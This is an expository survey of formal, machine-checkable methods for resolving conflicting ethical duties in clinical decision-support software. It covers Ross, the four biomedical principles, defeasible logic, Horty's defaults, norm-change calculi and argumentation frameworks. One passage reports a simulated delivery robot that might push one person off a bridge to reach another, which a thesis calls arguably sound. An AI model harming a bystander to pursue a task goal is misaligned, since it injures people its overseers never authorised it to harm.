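# Machine-checkable reasoning over conflicting ethical duties in decision-support software

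## Prima facie duties and software that gives advice

Decision-support software recommends an action to a person, who is free to reject it. Hospitals use it to suggest doses and warn of drug interactions, and care services use it to prompt staff and residents. Shops and streaming services use recommender systems, a common type that selects or ranks items such as meals, films or news stories for a user. Much of this advice raises no moral question, but some does because the person receiving it cannot fulfil all of their duties.

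The standard example is a patient who refuses treatment, such as an adult who has lost a lot of blood and declines a transfusion, even though the doctors expect serious harm without it. The doctors ought to respect the patient's decision and also protect the patient from harm. A program that advises them whether to accept the refusal, try once more to persuade the patient, or treat anyway needs a way to decide which duty prevails. Logicians, computer scientists and ethicists have proposed several ways to write such duties so that one program can reason with them and another can check the reasoning.

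### Ross's duties

Most of this work starts from a distinction made by the Scottish philosopher W. D. Ross (1930), in *The Right and the Good*. Ross was arguing against two simpler theories. Kant held that certain duties, such as keeping promises and telling the truth, admit no exception. G. E. Moore held that there is a single duty, to produce as much good as possible. Ross thought that people have several basic duties and that none of them is absolute. He called them prima facie duties. A prima facie duty holds unless a weightier duty overrides it in the case at hand. What one ought to do once every prima facie duty in the case has had its due is the all-things-considered duty, or in Ross's own phrase "duty proper". His list, which he did not claim was complete, runs as follows:

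- fidelity: keeping promises, including the implicit promise not to lie;
- reparation: making up for wrongs one has done;
- gratitude: returning services that others have done for one;
- justice: bringing about a distribution of happiness that matches merit;
- beneficence: improving the condition of other people;
- self-improvement: improving one's own virtue or intelligence;
- non-maleficence: not injuring others.

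Later in the same chapter, Ross includes justice and self-improvement under a general duty to produce as much good as possible, which is why the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William David Ross* (2010) counts five basic duties instead of seven. Ross also thought non-maleficence was generally more binding than beneficence (one may not ordinarily kill one person to keep another alive), though he saw no general rules for comparing the duties.

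Ross apologised for the term "prima facie duty" because "prima facie" suggests a first impression that may turn out to be false. He meant that if you have made a promise, that fact about your situation counts in favour of keeping it, even when something else counts for more.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a version of Ross's own example. You have agreed to meet a friend for coffee. On the way you come upon an accident with several victims, and you know enough first aid to keep them alive until the paramedics arrive. You cannot both meet your friend and help the victims. Meeting your friend is prima facie right because it keeps a promise and prima facie wrong because it leaves people without help. Helping the victims is prima facie right because it benefits them and prima facie wrong because it breaks the promise. For Ross, the right act is the one with the greatest balance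 of prima facie rightness over prima facie wrongness, which here is plainly helping the victims.

Moore's theory gives the same answer in this example, so Ross added a second one in which the two theories differ. Keeping a promise to one person would produce 1,000 units of good, and breaking it would produce 1,001 units for somebody else. Moore's theory requires you to break the promise. Ross doubted that anyone who thought about it would agree, and held that only a much larger difference could justify breaking it. If he is right, a program that only adds up expected benefits leaves out something morally relevant.

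The overridden duty also continues to matter. Ross wrote that people who break a promise for a good reason feel "not indeed shame or repentance, but certainly compunction", and recognise that they should make it up to the other person somehow. You owe your friend an explanation and probably another coffee. Any formal account of conflicting duties has to represent this.

### The four principles of biomedical ethics

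Medicine has a shorter list, and most of the software built for clinical conflicts takes its duties from there. Beauchamp and Childress, in *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*, a book that first appeared in 1979, defend four principles. The two men taught together at Georgetown University in the 1970s. Tom Beauchamp leaned towards judging acts by their consequences, and James Childress, under Ross's influence, towards rules of duty. They found that they could agree on the principles all the same. For a clinician the principles come to this, on the definitions in *Unexpected Complications of Novel Deep Brain Stimulation Treatments*, a paper on the ethics of brain implants:

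- respect for autonomy: act in line with the preferences that the patient has autonomously expressed;
- beneficence: act in the patient's best interests;
- non-maleficence: do the patient no harm;
- justice: act fairly, given the wider population of patients.

Respect for autonomy includes positive duties as well as a duty not to interfere. According to *Empirical investigation of the ethical reasoning of physicians and molecular biologists*, clinicians should disclose information, make sure the patient has understood it, and foster the patient's own decision. A doctor who goes back to a patient after a refusal may therefore be respecting the patient's autonomy or violating it, depending on whether the doctor means to explain or to wear the patient down.

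Beauchamp and Childress do not rank their principles in a fixed order. They hold that each principle binds only when no other moral consideration is strong enough to override it, and they reject the common reading that autonomy always takes priority. For example, quarantine restricts liberty to protect public health, and a doctor may breach confidentiality to warn someone in danger. To reach a decision from the principles, Beauchamp and Childress rely on specification, which narrows a principle until it applies to the kind of case at hand, and on balancing.

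In practice, the principles are treated less equally. *Proposal and Rationale for a Cardioethics Curriculum* describes autonomy as the principle that has come to dominate in Western ethics. Some writers want an explicit order. The bioethicist Diego Gracia places non-maleficence and justice on an upper level and beneficence and autonomy on a lower one. *Limits of life and ethical imperatives* applies his model to extremely premature babies. His order helps when a family demands treatment that would only cause pain. It helps much less with the refused transfusion, where the main conflict is between autonomy and beneficence, which are both on the lower level.

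People who accept all four principles can still give opposite advice about a patient who refuses treatment. According to *The care of the patients with hipoplastic left heart syndrome*, a competent patient who has the relevant information and time to consider it may refuse an intervention whether or not it would help. *Ethical conflicts experienced by intensive care unit health professionals*, a study from a South African hospital, treats autonomy as only prima facie, so the patient's right to life can override it.

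### Why ordinary logic fails

A problem arises if a programmer writes the duties as plain "ought" statements and lets a theorem prover work out the rest. A theorem prover is a program that derives conclusions by the rules of classical logic. The problem is easiest to see in the coffee example, where O means "you ought to", M means meeting your friend, H means helping the victims and ¬ means "not".

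OM and OH do not contradict each other, even if you cannot do both. Nor do OM and O¬M, strictly speaking, since the contradictory of "you ought to meet your friend" is "it is not the case that you ought to". A contradiction needs further principles, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas* gives two sets of them, each of which most systems of deontic logic (the logic of obligation and permission) accept. The first argument, fitted to this case, goes like this:

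1. You ought to meet your friend: OM.
2. You ought to help the victims: OH.
3. You cannot do both, so if you help, you necessarily do not meet your friend.
4. If doing one thing necessarily involves another, and you ought to do the first, then you ought to do the second.
5. So you ought not to meet your friend: O¬M (from 2, 3 and 4).
6. Nothing is both obligatory and forbidden: if OM, then ¬O¬M.
7. So it is not the case that you ought not to meet your friend: ¬O¬M (from 1 and 6).

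Lines 5 and 7 contradict each other. The second argument also leads to a contradiction, but in a different way. If you ought to do each of two things, you ought to do both, and if you ought to do something, you can do it. Together these principles imply that you can do both, which is false.

In classical logic, every statement follows from a contradiction. A hospital program that contained a contradiction could therefore derive all of "give the transfusion", "withhold the transfusion" and "discharge the patient".

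One way to avoid the contradiction is to give up a principle from each argument. Bernard Williams, for instance, rejected the step from two separate oughts to a joint one, and a common reply to the first argument is to reject line 4. The program then holds both oughts without contradiction, but it still gives the doctor two instructions that nobody can follow together. Another way is to delete the losing ought. Deleting OM restores consistency and yields the right advice, but it also removes the reason for the apology. The program would also have no basis for sending you on to the café if an ambulance crew were already at the scene.

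Another option is to write the exception into the rule, such as "keep your promises unless there has been an accident." This fits what Koons and Seung (1997), in *Defeasible Reasoning and Moral Dilemmas*, call the Classical Deductivist Model, in which all particular moral truths follow from general principles that have no exceptions. The list of exceptions is hard to finish, because promise-keeping also has exceptions for sick children, floods and fraudulent promises, and the exception for accidents needs exceptions of its own.

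A more careful programmer would mark the oughts as prima facie from the start. "There is a prima facie duty to meet your friend" and "there is a prima facie duty to help" are consistent in classical logic. But classical logic can't derive a recommendation from them without the further premise that a particular one of these duties prevails and nothing else in the situation matters more. Ross regarded the general duties as self-evident, like axioms, but thought that a verdict on a particular act never follows from them by logic and is at best a considered opinion.

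### Defeasible reasoning

Defeasible reasoning is reasoning whose conclusions one may have to withdraw on learning more. Deduction never works like that: a conclusion that follows from some premises still follows when one adds others. A defeasible rule is a rule whose conclusion holds unless a stronger rule or an exception blocks it. Three such rules are enough for the coffee:

- Rule 1: if you have promised to meet someone, go.
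- Rule 2: if injured people need your help, stay and help them. Rule 2 is stronger than rule 1, and it does not apply once paramedics have taken over.
- Rule 3: if you fail to keep a promise, make it up to the other person.

| Facts that the program has | What it concludes |
|---|---|
| You promised to meet your friend | Go to the café |
| You promised; there are injured people | Stay and help; make it up to your friend |
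| You promised; there are injured people; paramedics have taken over | Go to the café |

The rules are the same in every row. In the second row, rule 2 blocks rule 1's conclusion, but the promise is still recorded and rule 3 can use it. In the third row, the exception disables rule 2 and the promise takes effect again. This is much closer to what Ross described than deleting an ought.

The example works because somebody declared rule 2 the stronger. Without that statement, the program has two conflicting rules and no way to choose between them. The same problem arises when a single duty conflicts with itself, as when two people are drowning and you can reach only one. The philosopher John Horty, whose book *Reasons as Defaults* is reviewed in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, sets out two ways of deriving oughts from competing reasons. On the permissive one, an ought holds if at least one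 consistent way of applying the rules supports it, so you ought to save the first swimmer and you ought to save the second. On the cautious one, an ought holds only if every such way supports it, so you ought only to save one or the other. The difference is considerable for software that gives advice, because the user would see a conflict under the first approach and a free choice under the second.

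### What "machine-checkable" means

A derivation is the recorded chain of steps from facts and rules to a conclusion. Reasoning is machine-checkable, in the sense that matters here, when a program can verify each step from the recorded premises to the recommendation. For the refused transfusion a derivation might look like this:

1. Fact: the patient has refused the transfusion.
2. Fact: a clinician has found the patient competent and informed.
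3. Fact: the doctors expect serious harm without the transfusion.
4. Rule A (autonomy): if a competent and informed patient refuses a treatment, do not give it.
5. Rule B (beneficence): if a treatment would prevent serious harm, give it.
6. Priority: where both rules apply, rule A prevails.
7. Rule A applies (from 1, 2 and 4).
8. Rule B applies (from 3 and 5).
9. Recommendation: do not give the transfusion. Rule B applies, and rule A overrides it (from 6, 7 and 8).

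The checking program confirms that the facts meet the conditions of each rule, that the rules and the priority really are in the rule set, and that line 9 follows. Because the rules are defeasible it has to do one thing more, which is to search the whole rule set for any other rule or exception that would block rule A. In a deductive proof one can check a step by looking only at the lines it cites. Here a missing fact or a forgotten exception can change the result. (Other machine checks test a property of an entire rule set, such as whether it can ever produce contradictory advice.)

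The check covers only the steps, so the derivation above passes even if the clinician misjudged the patient's competence or line 6 is morally wrong. A doctor who believes that the right to life should prevail can at least see that line 6 is the one to dispute, and reversing it reverses the recommendation.

The competing methods differ mainly in what they put in place of line 6. Priority-based methods have people state in advance which rules, values or duties override which others. Argumentation methods build an argument for each duty and compute which arguments survive attack by the others. Weighting methods give each duty or circumstance a number and recommend the act with the best total. Methods that learn from cases infer a general principle from conflicts that ethicists have already decided. Some people instead want the software to set out the facts and the duties and leave the decision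 to the doctor.

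## Ranking duties by rules, exceptions and priorities

With priority-based methods, domain experts settle line 6 before any patient arrives. They write each duty as a general rule, add exceptions as they find them, and rank the rules that conflict.

The main advantage of writing exceptions separately is that the general rules stay short. In *A Defeasible Logic Implementation of Ethical Reasoning*, Dennis and Perea del Olmo (2021) encode Covid-19 guidance this way. Their general rules are that everyone ought to get vaccinated and wear a face mask, and that unvaccinated people ought not to go to work or to the pub. Separate lines contain the exceptions. A medical reason against the vaccine removes the duty to get vaccinated, an exemption removes the duty to wear a mask, and the ban on going to work does not apply to key workers.

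The program derives different duties for two unvaccinated women. Ms L. has no special circumstances, so she ought to get vaccinated, wear a mask and stay away from work and the pub. Ms C. is a key worker with a medical reason not to be vaccinated, so she ought only to wear a mask and stay away from the pub. If the government later let carers go to work as well, a programmer would add one rule and one priority and change nothing else. In classical logic, the programmer would have to rewrite the general rule, and the program could apply it only after establishing that none of the listed exceptions holds.

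Every conclusion comes with a derivation, where a doctor can find the rule or priority to dispute. The program can also prove that a recommendation does not follow, so the doctor can see which rule blocked it. Dennis and Perea del Olmo argue that keeping exceptions apart from rules makes the whole set easier for the people affected to understand, though they report no test of this.

The technique is well established. According to the Flora-2 manual page *Defeasible Reasoning*, Donald Nute introduced defeasible logic in 1994. Covington and colleagues wrote the first implementation, d-Prolog, in 1997, according to *Defeasible Reasoning via Datalog¬* (2021). Developers have since often translated such logics into general logic-programming languages so that they run on newer hardware.

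### Facts, rules and proofs in defeasible logic

A defeasible theory consists of facts, rules and a priority relation. Dennis and Perea del Olmo use a version with three kinds of rule:

- A strict rule has no exceptions: whales are mammals.
- A defeasible rule allows exceptions: mammals generally live on dry land.
- A defeater can block a conclusion but can't establish one: whales do not live on dry land.

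If Charly is a whale and the defeater is stronger than the defeasible rule, the program can't conclude that Charly lives on dry land. It doesn't conclude that Charly lives elsewhere either, because a defeater only blocks conclusions. For the program to conclude that Charly lives elsewhere, the programmer would have to write the line about whales as a defeasible rule.

The priority relation ranks rules by strength. It is transitive, so if A is stronger than B and B is stronger than C, then A is stronger than C. It may leave some pairs of rules unranked.

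The logic has two tests for a statement. A statement is *definitely provable* if it is a fact or the conclusion of a strict rule whose conditions are all definitely provable. Priorities do not affect this test.

A statement q is *defeasibly provable* if it is definitely provable, or if it passes all of these checks:

1. Some strict or defeasible rule concludes q, and every condition of that rule is defeasibly provable.
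2. The opposite of q is not definitely provable.
3. Every rule for the opposite of q, defeaters included, either has a condition that is not defeasibly provable or loses to a stronger rule for q whose own conditions are defeasibly provable.

Logicians write +Δq when q is definitely provable and +∂q when it is defeasibly provable. They write −Δq when the program has proved that q is not definitely provable, and −∂q when it has proved that q is not defeasibly provable. The program proves this by checking every rule that could yield q and finding that each one fails. Checks 2 and 3 need these negative proofs.

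In the refused transfusion, rule A (a competent and informed patient has refused, so do not give it) is stronger than rule B (it would prevent serious harm, so give it). The program tests "do not give it" as follows:

1. Rule A concludes it, and the facts satisfy rule A's conditions.
2. No fact or strict rule establishes "give it".
3. Rule B concludes "give it", and the facts satisfy its condition too, but rule A is stronger.

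So the program recommends withholding the transfusion. "Give it" fails at check 3 because rule A opposes it and no rule for giving the transfusion is stronger than rule A. If the programmer deletes the priority, both statements fail and the program recommends nothing. This is safer than deriving everything, as the classical program would, but it leaves the doctor without advice.

Dennis and Perea del Olmo add an "ought" operator and a further check. An "ought" statement has two opposites. For example, "the doctor ought to treat" conflicts with both "it is not the case that the doctor ought to treat" and "the doctor ought not to treat". Their version applies check 3 to both opposites. They expect this to prevent the program from deriving both a duty to treat and a duty not to treat, but they leave the formal proof for later work.

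Defeasible logic has many versions, and Flora-2's manual page warns that they differ subtly in the details of their proof theories. The same rules can therefore yield different advice in different programs, so readers need to know which version produced a derivation to interpret it.

### Horty's default theories

John Horty's theory starts from similar ingredients, but it tests whole sets of rules together. It has a set of facts, a set of defaults (his name for defeasible rules) and a priority relation. In the simplest case the priorities are fixed in advance. A *scenario* is any set of defaults that a reasoner might choose to rely on. Relative to a scenario, a default is:

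- *triggered* if its condition follows from the facts and the scenario's conclusions;
- *conflicted* if its conclusion contradicts the facts and the scenario's conclusions;
- *defeated* if a stronger triggered default supports a conclusion incompatible with its own;
- *binding* if it is triggered and neither conflicted nor defeated.

A *proper scenario* contains exactly the defaults that are binding in it, and each of them must rest in the end on the facts, so that a group of defaults can't support one another in a circle. The refused transfusion has two defaults and hence four scenarios:

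| Defaults in the scenario | Defaults binding in it | Proper? |
|---|---|---|
| None | A | No |
| A | A | Yes |
| B | None | No |
| A and B | None | No |

In the third row, A is triggered but conflicts with B's conclusion, and the stronger A defeats B. In the fourth row, the two conclusions contradict each other, so both defaults are conflicted. Only the scenario with A alone remains, and the doctor ought to do what follows from it.

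Without the priority, there would be two proper scenarios, one for each duty. The review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews illustrates this with Richard Nixon, who was both a Quaker and a Republican. If the default that Quakers are pacifists takes priority over the default that Republicans are not, the only conclusion is that Nixon was a pacifist. When defeasible logic draws no conclusion from an unranked conflict, Horty's theory can show the user both options.

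Horty treats the condition of a triggered default as a reason. The expected harm therefore remains a reason to give the transfusion, even though the refusal defeats it. The theory fits well with Ross's view that overridden duties continue to matter.

Horty's paper *Reasons as Defaults* (2007), which preceded his book of the same name, takes up two complications. One is that people also reason about priorities. Suppose a hospital policy ranks autonomy above beneficence, and a court has ordered treatment for one particular patient. Horty lets defaults have priorities as their conclusions:

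- Default C: if the policy applies, A outranks B.
- Default D: if a court has ordered treatment, B outranks A.
- Default E: if a policy and a court order conflict, D outranks C.

To test a scenario, the program works out the ranking the scenario implies, then checks whether the scenario is proper under that ranking. The scenario with B, D and E passes, but the one with A, C and E fails because E makes D stronger than C, and D then defeats C. The program therefore recommends the transfusion, and it now derives the priority at line 6. That derivation still has to start from something underived, in this case default E, which someone wrote in.

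Some facts stop a reason from counting at all, rather than outweighing it. If a relative threatened the patient into refusing, the doctor need not weigh the expected harm against the refusal, because the refusal no longer counts. Horty represents this with a default whose conclusion is that rule A, which makes the refusal a reason, is excluded. An excluded default is no longer triggered, so the doctor has no reason to follow the refusal and nothing to make up for when overriding it.

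The philosopher Jonathan Dancy argues that moral reasoning cannot rest on general principles, because a fact that counts in favour of an act in one case may count for nothing, or even against it, in another. Under Horty's theory, one can accept Dancy's premise without his conclusion, because the same general defaults can make a refusal a reason in one case and exclude it as a reason in another.

An exception in a rule set can either cancel an obligation or override it, a distinction Van der Torre and Tan draw in *An Update Semantics for Defeasible Obligations* (1999). In their example, taken from housing regulations, a cottage should not have a fence, but a cottage next to a cliff should have a white one. The cliff cancels the ban, so the owner has nothing to regret. A promise broken to prevent a disaster is overridden but remains in force as a prima facie obligation. If a programmer writes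 every override as a cancellation, the software will leave out the apology that Ross insisted is owed for a broken promise.

The distinction also matters when reviewing past conduct. The same regulations add that if there is a fence, it should be white. An inspector who finds a white fence needs to know whether it is a permitted exception or a violation that the owner has made less serious. Van der Torre and Tan treat it as a violation unless a more specific obligation overrides the ban, so that offenders cannot excuse themselves by calling their conduct exceptional. A hospital reviewing a treatment given against a patient's wishes must answer the same question.

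### The case of Mrs A.

Dennis and Perea del Olmo tested their program on a published case study of a patient who refuses treatment. Mrs A. is 88 and lives alone, and her only relative is a daughter in the same city. She came into hospital with anaemia, swollen lower legs and fluid in the abdomen. Her haemoglobin had fallen from 12 to 4 in six months. The cause may be bleeding in the stomach, which would kill her if untreated, and the doctors need to begin with a gastroscopy, a camera examination of the stomach. Mrs A. refuses any further examination or treatment. One doubt is whether she can decide for herself, since haemoglobin this low can affect judgement.

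These are the rules in plain English, with the original labels. All are defeasible except df1, which is a defeater.

| Label | If | Then |
|---|---|---|
| d1 | haemoglobin is low | the patient has anaemia |
| d2 | the patient has anaemia | her stomach is bleeding |
| d3 | her stomach is bleeding | she will die |
| d5 | she will die | the doctor ought to treat her |
| d4 | the doctor ought to treat her | the doctor ought to examine her |
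| d10, d11 | the doctor ought to examine or treat her | the doctor ought to obtain her consent |
| d7 | the patient has anaemia | she is not in her right mind |
| d8 | she has a living will | she is in her right mind |
| d9 | she is not in her right mind | the doctor ought to consult her next of kin |
| d6 | she is not in her right mind | she has not refused consent |
| df1 | she has refused consent to an action | the doctor ought not to perform it |

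The defeater df1 is stronger than d4, d5, d9, d10 and d11. Rule d8 is stronger than d7, and d6 is stronger than df1. A living will is a formal document in which a person decides about treatment in advance, usually to refuse it.

Dennis and Perea del Olmo ran three variants. The last column gives what follows from the definitions printed in their paper.

| Variant | Reported advice | Advice under the printed definitions |
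|---|---|---|
| No refusal | Obtain consent, examine, treat, consult next of kin | The same |
| Refusal of treatment | Obtain consent, examine, treat, consult next of kin | Consult next of kin |
| Refusal of treatment, with a living will | None | None |

In the first variant, low haemoglobin leads through d1, d2 and d3 to expected death, and d5 then yields a duty to treat. The duties to examine and to obtain consent follow from the duty to treat. Anaemia also raises doubt about her capacity, which creates a duty to consult the next of kin.

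The second variant is where the reported advice and the definitions part. The refusal goes in as a fact, and the derivation then runs as follows:

1. A fact is definitely provable, and so also defeasibly provable. Mrs A.'s refusal therefore satisfies the condition of df1.
2. The defeater opposes the duty to treat. By check 3, that duty survives only if an applicable rule for treating is stronger than df1.
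3. The only rule for treating is d5, which is weaker. So the duty to treat is not provable.
4. The duty to examine rests on the duty to treat, and the duty to obtain consent rests on one or the other. Both fail.
5. Anaemia still implies, by d7, that Mrs A. is not in her right mind, and d9 then gives the duty to consult her next of kin.

Rule d6 does not save the duty to treat, even though it concludes that a patient who is not in her right mind has not refused. Check 2 blocks the rule because the refusal is already a fact. The rule's priority over df1 doesn't help either. Under the printed definitions, a stronger rule can defend the duty to treat only if it concludes that the doctor ought to treat, and d6 concludes nothing about treatment.

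That priority suggests that Dennis and Perea del Olmo intended doubts about capacity to switch off the refusal. A program that let any stronger applicable rule disable a defeater would produce all three reported results, and their Prolog code may work in a similar way. Another repair keeps the definitions but enters the refusal as a defeasible rule without conditions instead of as a fact. Then d6 can block the refusal in the second variant but not in the third, where the living will makes Mrs A. count as being in her right mind, and all three outputs match the reported results.

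How one sentence is entered decides whether the program advises a doctor to treat a woman who has refused treatment or to telephone her daughter. A program that checked derivations against the printed definitions would have caught the mismatch. A simpler check would also have given a warning by showing that four of the seven stated priorities, including that of d6 over df1, have no effect because they rank rules whose conclusions never conflict.

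The third variant shows the difference between blocking a duty and imposing one. Because df1 is a defeater, the program reaches no conclusion about whether the doctor ought to treat Mrs A. If df1 were a defeasible rule, the same facts would produce an explicit duty not to treat her, which a doctor could hardly mistake for missing information.

Some of the rules are also medically questionable. Stomach bleeding "might" be the cause of her anaemia, and anaemia "can" affect her judgement, but the rules presume both until something blocks them. A living will records what a patient decided when she was in her right mind, but doesn't show that she still is. Rule d8 gives the intended result through a false statement about her present condition, which a reviewer would see in the derivation.

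### What the rules cannot express

Dennis and Perea del Olmo acknowledge other weaknesses. The program's output includes duties to obtain consent and to examine Mrs A., but it doesn't specify that consent must come first or that the duty to examine depends on her answer. They considered making consent a condition of the examination. That would need a separate rule requiring the doctor to ask for consent when bleeding is suspected, and it would lose the connection they wanted, in which the duty to examine creates the duty to ask. A referee pointed out that the rules could mention points in time explicitly, but this would make them longer and harder for outsiders to follow, which gives up part of the method's main advantage.

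The program also can't reason from ends to means. When the two researchers tried to represent the debate on vaccine passports, they used one rule that a government ought to enable international travel and another that vaccine passports would enable it. The program could not infer from these rules a duty to introduce vaccine passports. The researchers suggest that the logic should at least allow an inference from "X brings about Y" and "you ought to bring about Y" to "you ought to do X".

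As it stands, that principle would create too many duties. The argument against classical logic in the previous section relied on the opposite inference, from a duty to whatever it necessarily involves. This principle makes any *sufficient* means of fulfilling a duty a duty itself. If the doctor ought to examine Mrs A., and sedating her against her will would make the examination possible, the principle yields a duty to sedate her unless another rule blocks it. Someone would have to foresee each objectionable means and write a rule against it.

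Dennis and Perea del Olmo's most general objection is that the outcomes are ethical only if people specify the rules and priorities correctly. They suggest that a program could learn the priorities from ethicists' judgements, and that users or other affected people might change them once the software is in use.

*Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, a master's thesis from Saarland University (Dargasz, 2025), shows how much one priority can affect what a robot does. Dargasz built a simulated delivery robot that uses Horty's defaults and learns both its reasons and their priorities from feedback. As it crosses a narrow bridge, the robot has a duty to rescue people who have fallen into the water and a duty not to push anyone off the bridge. Dargasz notes that a robot that had learned to put rescue first might push one person into the river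 to reach another, and regards this as arguably sound reasoning. Ross would have put the duty not to push first, because he thought the duty not to injure was generally more binding than the duty to help.

Ranking single rules also works poorly when several weaker reasons support the same conclusion. *The Logic of Reasons* lists the accrual of reasons, or how they add up, among the issues that Horty and the philosopher John Pollock left out or treated inadequately. In the defeasible logic above, one stronger rule is enough to defeat each opposing rule, so ten weaker reasons together have no more effect than the strongest of them. Suppose that neither the expected harm nor the needs of a patient's young children would justify overriding a refusal, but someone thinks that the two together would. The programmer then has to write and rank another rule for the combination. With n reasons on one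 side, there are 2ⁿ − 1 possible combinations, or 1,023 for ten reasons. Most will never need their own rule, but each one that does makes ranking less effective at keeping the rules short.

### Norms that change over time

Some recent work replaces hand-written priorities with a principle that generates them. *A Defeasible Deontic Calculus for Resolving Norm Conflicts* (Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus, 2024) studies what one person wants when that person's instructions have changed over time. Its calculus relies on how norms pass between general and specific acts. An obligation passes from the specific act to the general one, so if you must wear a helmet, you must wear head protection. Prohibitions pass the other way, so if you must not cook, you must not cook vegetables. Where the inherited norms contradict each other, the later instruction prevails.

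The order of the instructions can therefore change the result. If a patient says "no blood products" and later "you may give me albumin", which is a blood product, the permission makes an exception and the rest of the ban stands. If she gives the same instructions in the opposite order, the ban covers albumin too. The calculus produces both results without anyone ranking the two instructions or editing the earlier one.

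Many systems instead let the more specific norm prevail. Olson and colleagues call this principle a red herring. Someone can consistently say "you must cook on Monday" and "you cannot cook vegetables in the morning", because you can cook something else. The specific norm seems to prevail only because the two norms never conflicted. Olson and colleagues prove this for several combinations of obligations, prohibitions and options.

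The argument is convincing for one person's successive wishes, but less so for a written code. In the cottage regulations, if the duty to put up a fence next to a cliff predates the general ban on fences, the calculus lets the ban prevail even at the cliff edge, which few legislators would want. Olson and colleagues acknowledge the difference, noting that Horty's earlier work on norm conflicts, which is concerned with legal theory, treats norms as an unordered set. The calculus was designed for cases like a patient's instructions, while hospital guidelines are more like regulations.

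Even for patients, the most recent statement isn't always the one to follow. Someone may refuse a treatment in a living will and agree to it months later while confused. The calculus treats each statement as direct evidence of what the speaker believes and leaves the speaker's reliability to future work, so it would follow the later statement. Dennis and Perea del Olmo's rules do include one for doubts about capacity, although it is crude.

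Piazza and Sabatini (2025), in *A Logic for Default Deontic Reasoning*, address the need to search the whole rule set when checking a defeasible derivation. They attach two lists of statements to each line of a proof. The first contains what the premises must imply for the rules to apply, and the second contains what they must not imply. Their example is the Jewish norm that a man who prays ought to wear tefillin (small leather boxes containing verses of scripture), unless it is night. "It is night" goes on the second list, and a program can check the line against the lists attached to it.

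In this example the exception becomes part of the rule's own annotation. That makes the step easier to check, but it moves back towards rules that carry their own exceptions. Piazza and Sabatini also prove that their system can derive every conclusion supported by at least one acceptable way of applying the norms. They prefer this to the cautious reading because they think the cautious reading would rule out too many genuine obligations. A doctor facing an unranked conflict therefore gets a derivation for each duty, but the system does not choose between them.

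The most recent of these papers, *Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms* (Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus, 2026), connects norms with plans. In its example, a woman called Karli says, "Do not share my medical records." After she marries, she allows the software to tell her husband about her prescriptions, and once she has children, she tells it to share her health conditions with them. The software must follow her current wishes whenever somebody asks.

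A plan here is an ordered list of actions with conditions that must hold before it can start, including that the person concerned currently permits it. The program works out whether she does from her instructions and their order. A later permission makes an exception to an earlier ban if the ban covers everything the permission allows. In every other conflict, the ban prevails. A narrow ban therefore beats a broad permission whichever came first. This restores the preference for the more specific norm, a preference the 2024 paper had explained away. It returns because the logic has changed so that permission to share medical records now implies permission to share prescriptions, which conflicts with a ban on sharing prescriptions.

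The program also needs a default for acts that no permission or prohibition covers. What the 2026 paper calls prohibitive closure makes an act impermissible unless a permission covers it, while permissive closure makes it permissible unless a prohibition covers it. Olson and colleagues recommend prohibitive closure for sensitive acts such as sharing personal information and permissive closure for simple acts such as walking. Clinical decisions are harder to sort into these two groups. A program using prohibitive closure would withhold emergency treatment from an unconscious patient who had never expressed a wish, and one using permissive closure could disclose the records of a patient who had never thought to object.

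They tested the method with SocialBot, a dialogue program that tells users about one another's preferences when the owner of the information allows it. They generated 1,536 short dialogues covering the combinations of conflict, preference and question that the program could handle, and themselves wrote the correct reply to each. SocialBot answered every question correctly. This is good evidence that the program implements its rules, but weaker evidence that the rules capture what people mean. In one dialogue, Plato says that nobody may share his preferences about drinks with Socrates, and then that his preferences about juice may be shared. Socrates asks what Plato likes, and the correct reply is "I can't say." A person might well have taken the remark about juice as an exception, and the test does not show which reading Plato intended.

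Planning answers part of the objection about Mrs A. If her consent is a condition of the plan to examine her, the program must establish that she consents before the examination starts. But the program has no duty to ask her, because norms in this system only restrain plans it has already formed. The system treats even an obligation as a permission, so Karli's instruction to share her health conditions with her children never causes the software to contact them. A duty of beneficence that can permit help but never require it is weaker than the duty doctors have.

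The system also follows one person's norms at a time, and Olson and colleagues say it cannot weigh several people's norms against one another. Mrs A.'s doctor has to weigh them, because her refusal, her daughter's views and the hospital's duty to protect Mrs A. come from different sources, and the most recent one shouldn't necessarily prevail.

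## Setting arguments for each duty against one another

Argumentation methods suit cases where the parties disagree. Mrs A., her daughter and the hospital would each contribute arguments in their own terms, and the program would work out which of those arguments can be accepted together. Nobody has to merge the three views into one ranked set of rules first, and anyone who dislikes the result can look up which argument defeated theirs.

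Setting arguments against one another is useful because people can disagree about what to do without anyone having made a mistake. Bench-Capon gives the example of taxes in *Persuasion in Practical Argument Using Value-based Argumentation Frameworks*. Some people want to raise them to promote equality, and others want to lower them to promote enterprise. Each side may accept the other's predictions and agree that equality and enterprise are both good. No further fact or proof would end the dispute, because they prefer different values. A set of arguments can show both sides where they disagree, while a single ethical code would have to take a side before the program ran.

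### Arguments, attacks and extensions

This approach builds on the argumentation framework, which the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung introduced in 1995. A framework consists of a set of arguments and a relation that specifies which arguments attack which. It leaves out what the arguments are about, so one can draw a debate as points joined by arrows.

Three arguments about the refused transfusion are enough to show how it works:

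- *Refusal*: the patient has refused the transfusion, so do not give it.
- *Harm*: the patient will come to serious harm without the transfusion, so give it.
- *Delirium*: the patient was delirious when refusing, so the refusal does not count.

Refusal and Harm attack each other, because nobody can act on both. Delirium attacks Refusal, and nothing attacks Delirium. Dung's definitions then build on one another:

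- A set of arguments is *conflict-free* if no member attacks a member.
- A set *defends* an argument if, for every attacker of that argument, some member of the set attacks the attacker.
- A set is *admissible* if it is conflict-free and defends all its members.
- A *complete* extension is an admissible set that contains every argument it defends.
- The *grounded* extension is the smallest complete extension.
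- A *preferred* extension is a complete extension that no larger one contains.
- A *stable* extension is a conflict-free set that attacks every argument outside it.

Refusal on its own is conflict-free, and it answers the attack from Harm by attacking back. But it has no answer to Delirium, so it is not admissible. Harm on its own is admissible but not complete, because it leaves out Delirium, which needs no defence. The only complete extension contains Delirium and Harm, and the program recommends the transfusion. The result changes if the patient was lucid and Delirium drops out:

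| Extension | With Delirium | Without Delirium |
|---|---|---|
| Grounded | Delirium and Harm | Empty |
| Preferred | Delirium and Harm | Refusal alone; Harm alone |
| Stable | Delirium and Harm | Refusal alone; Harm alone |

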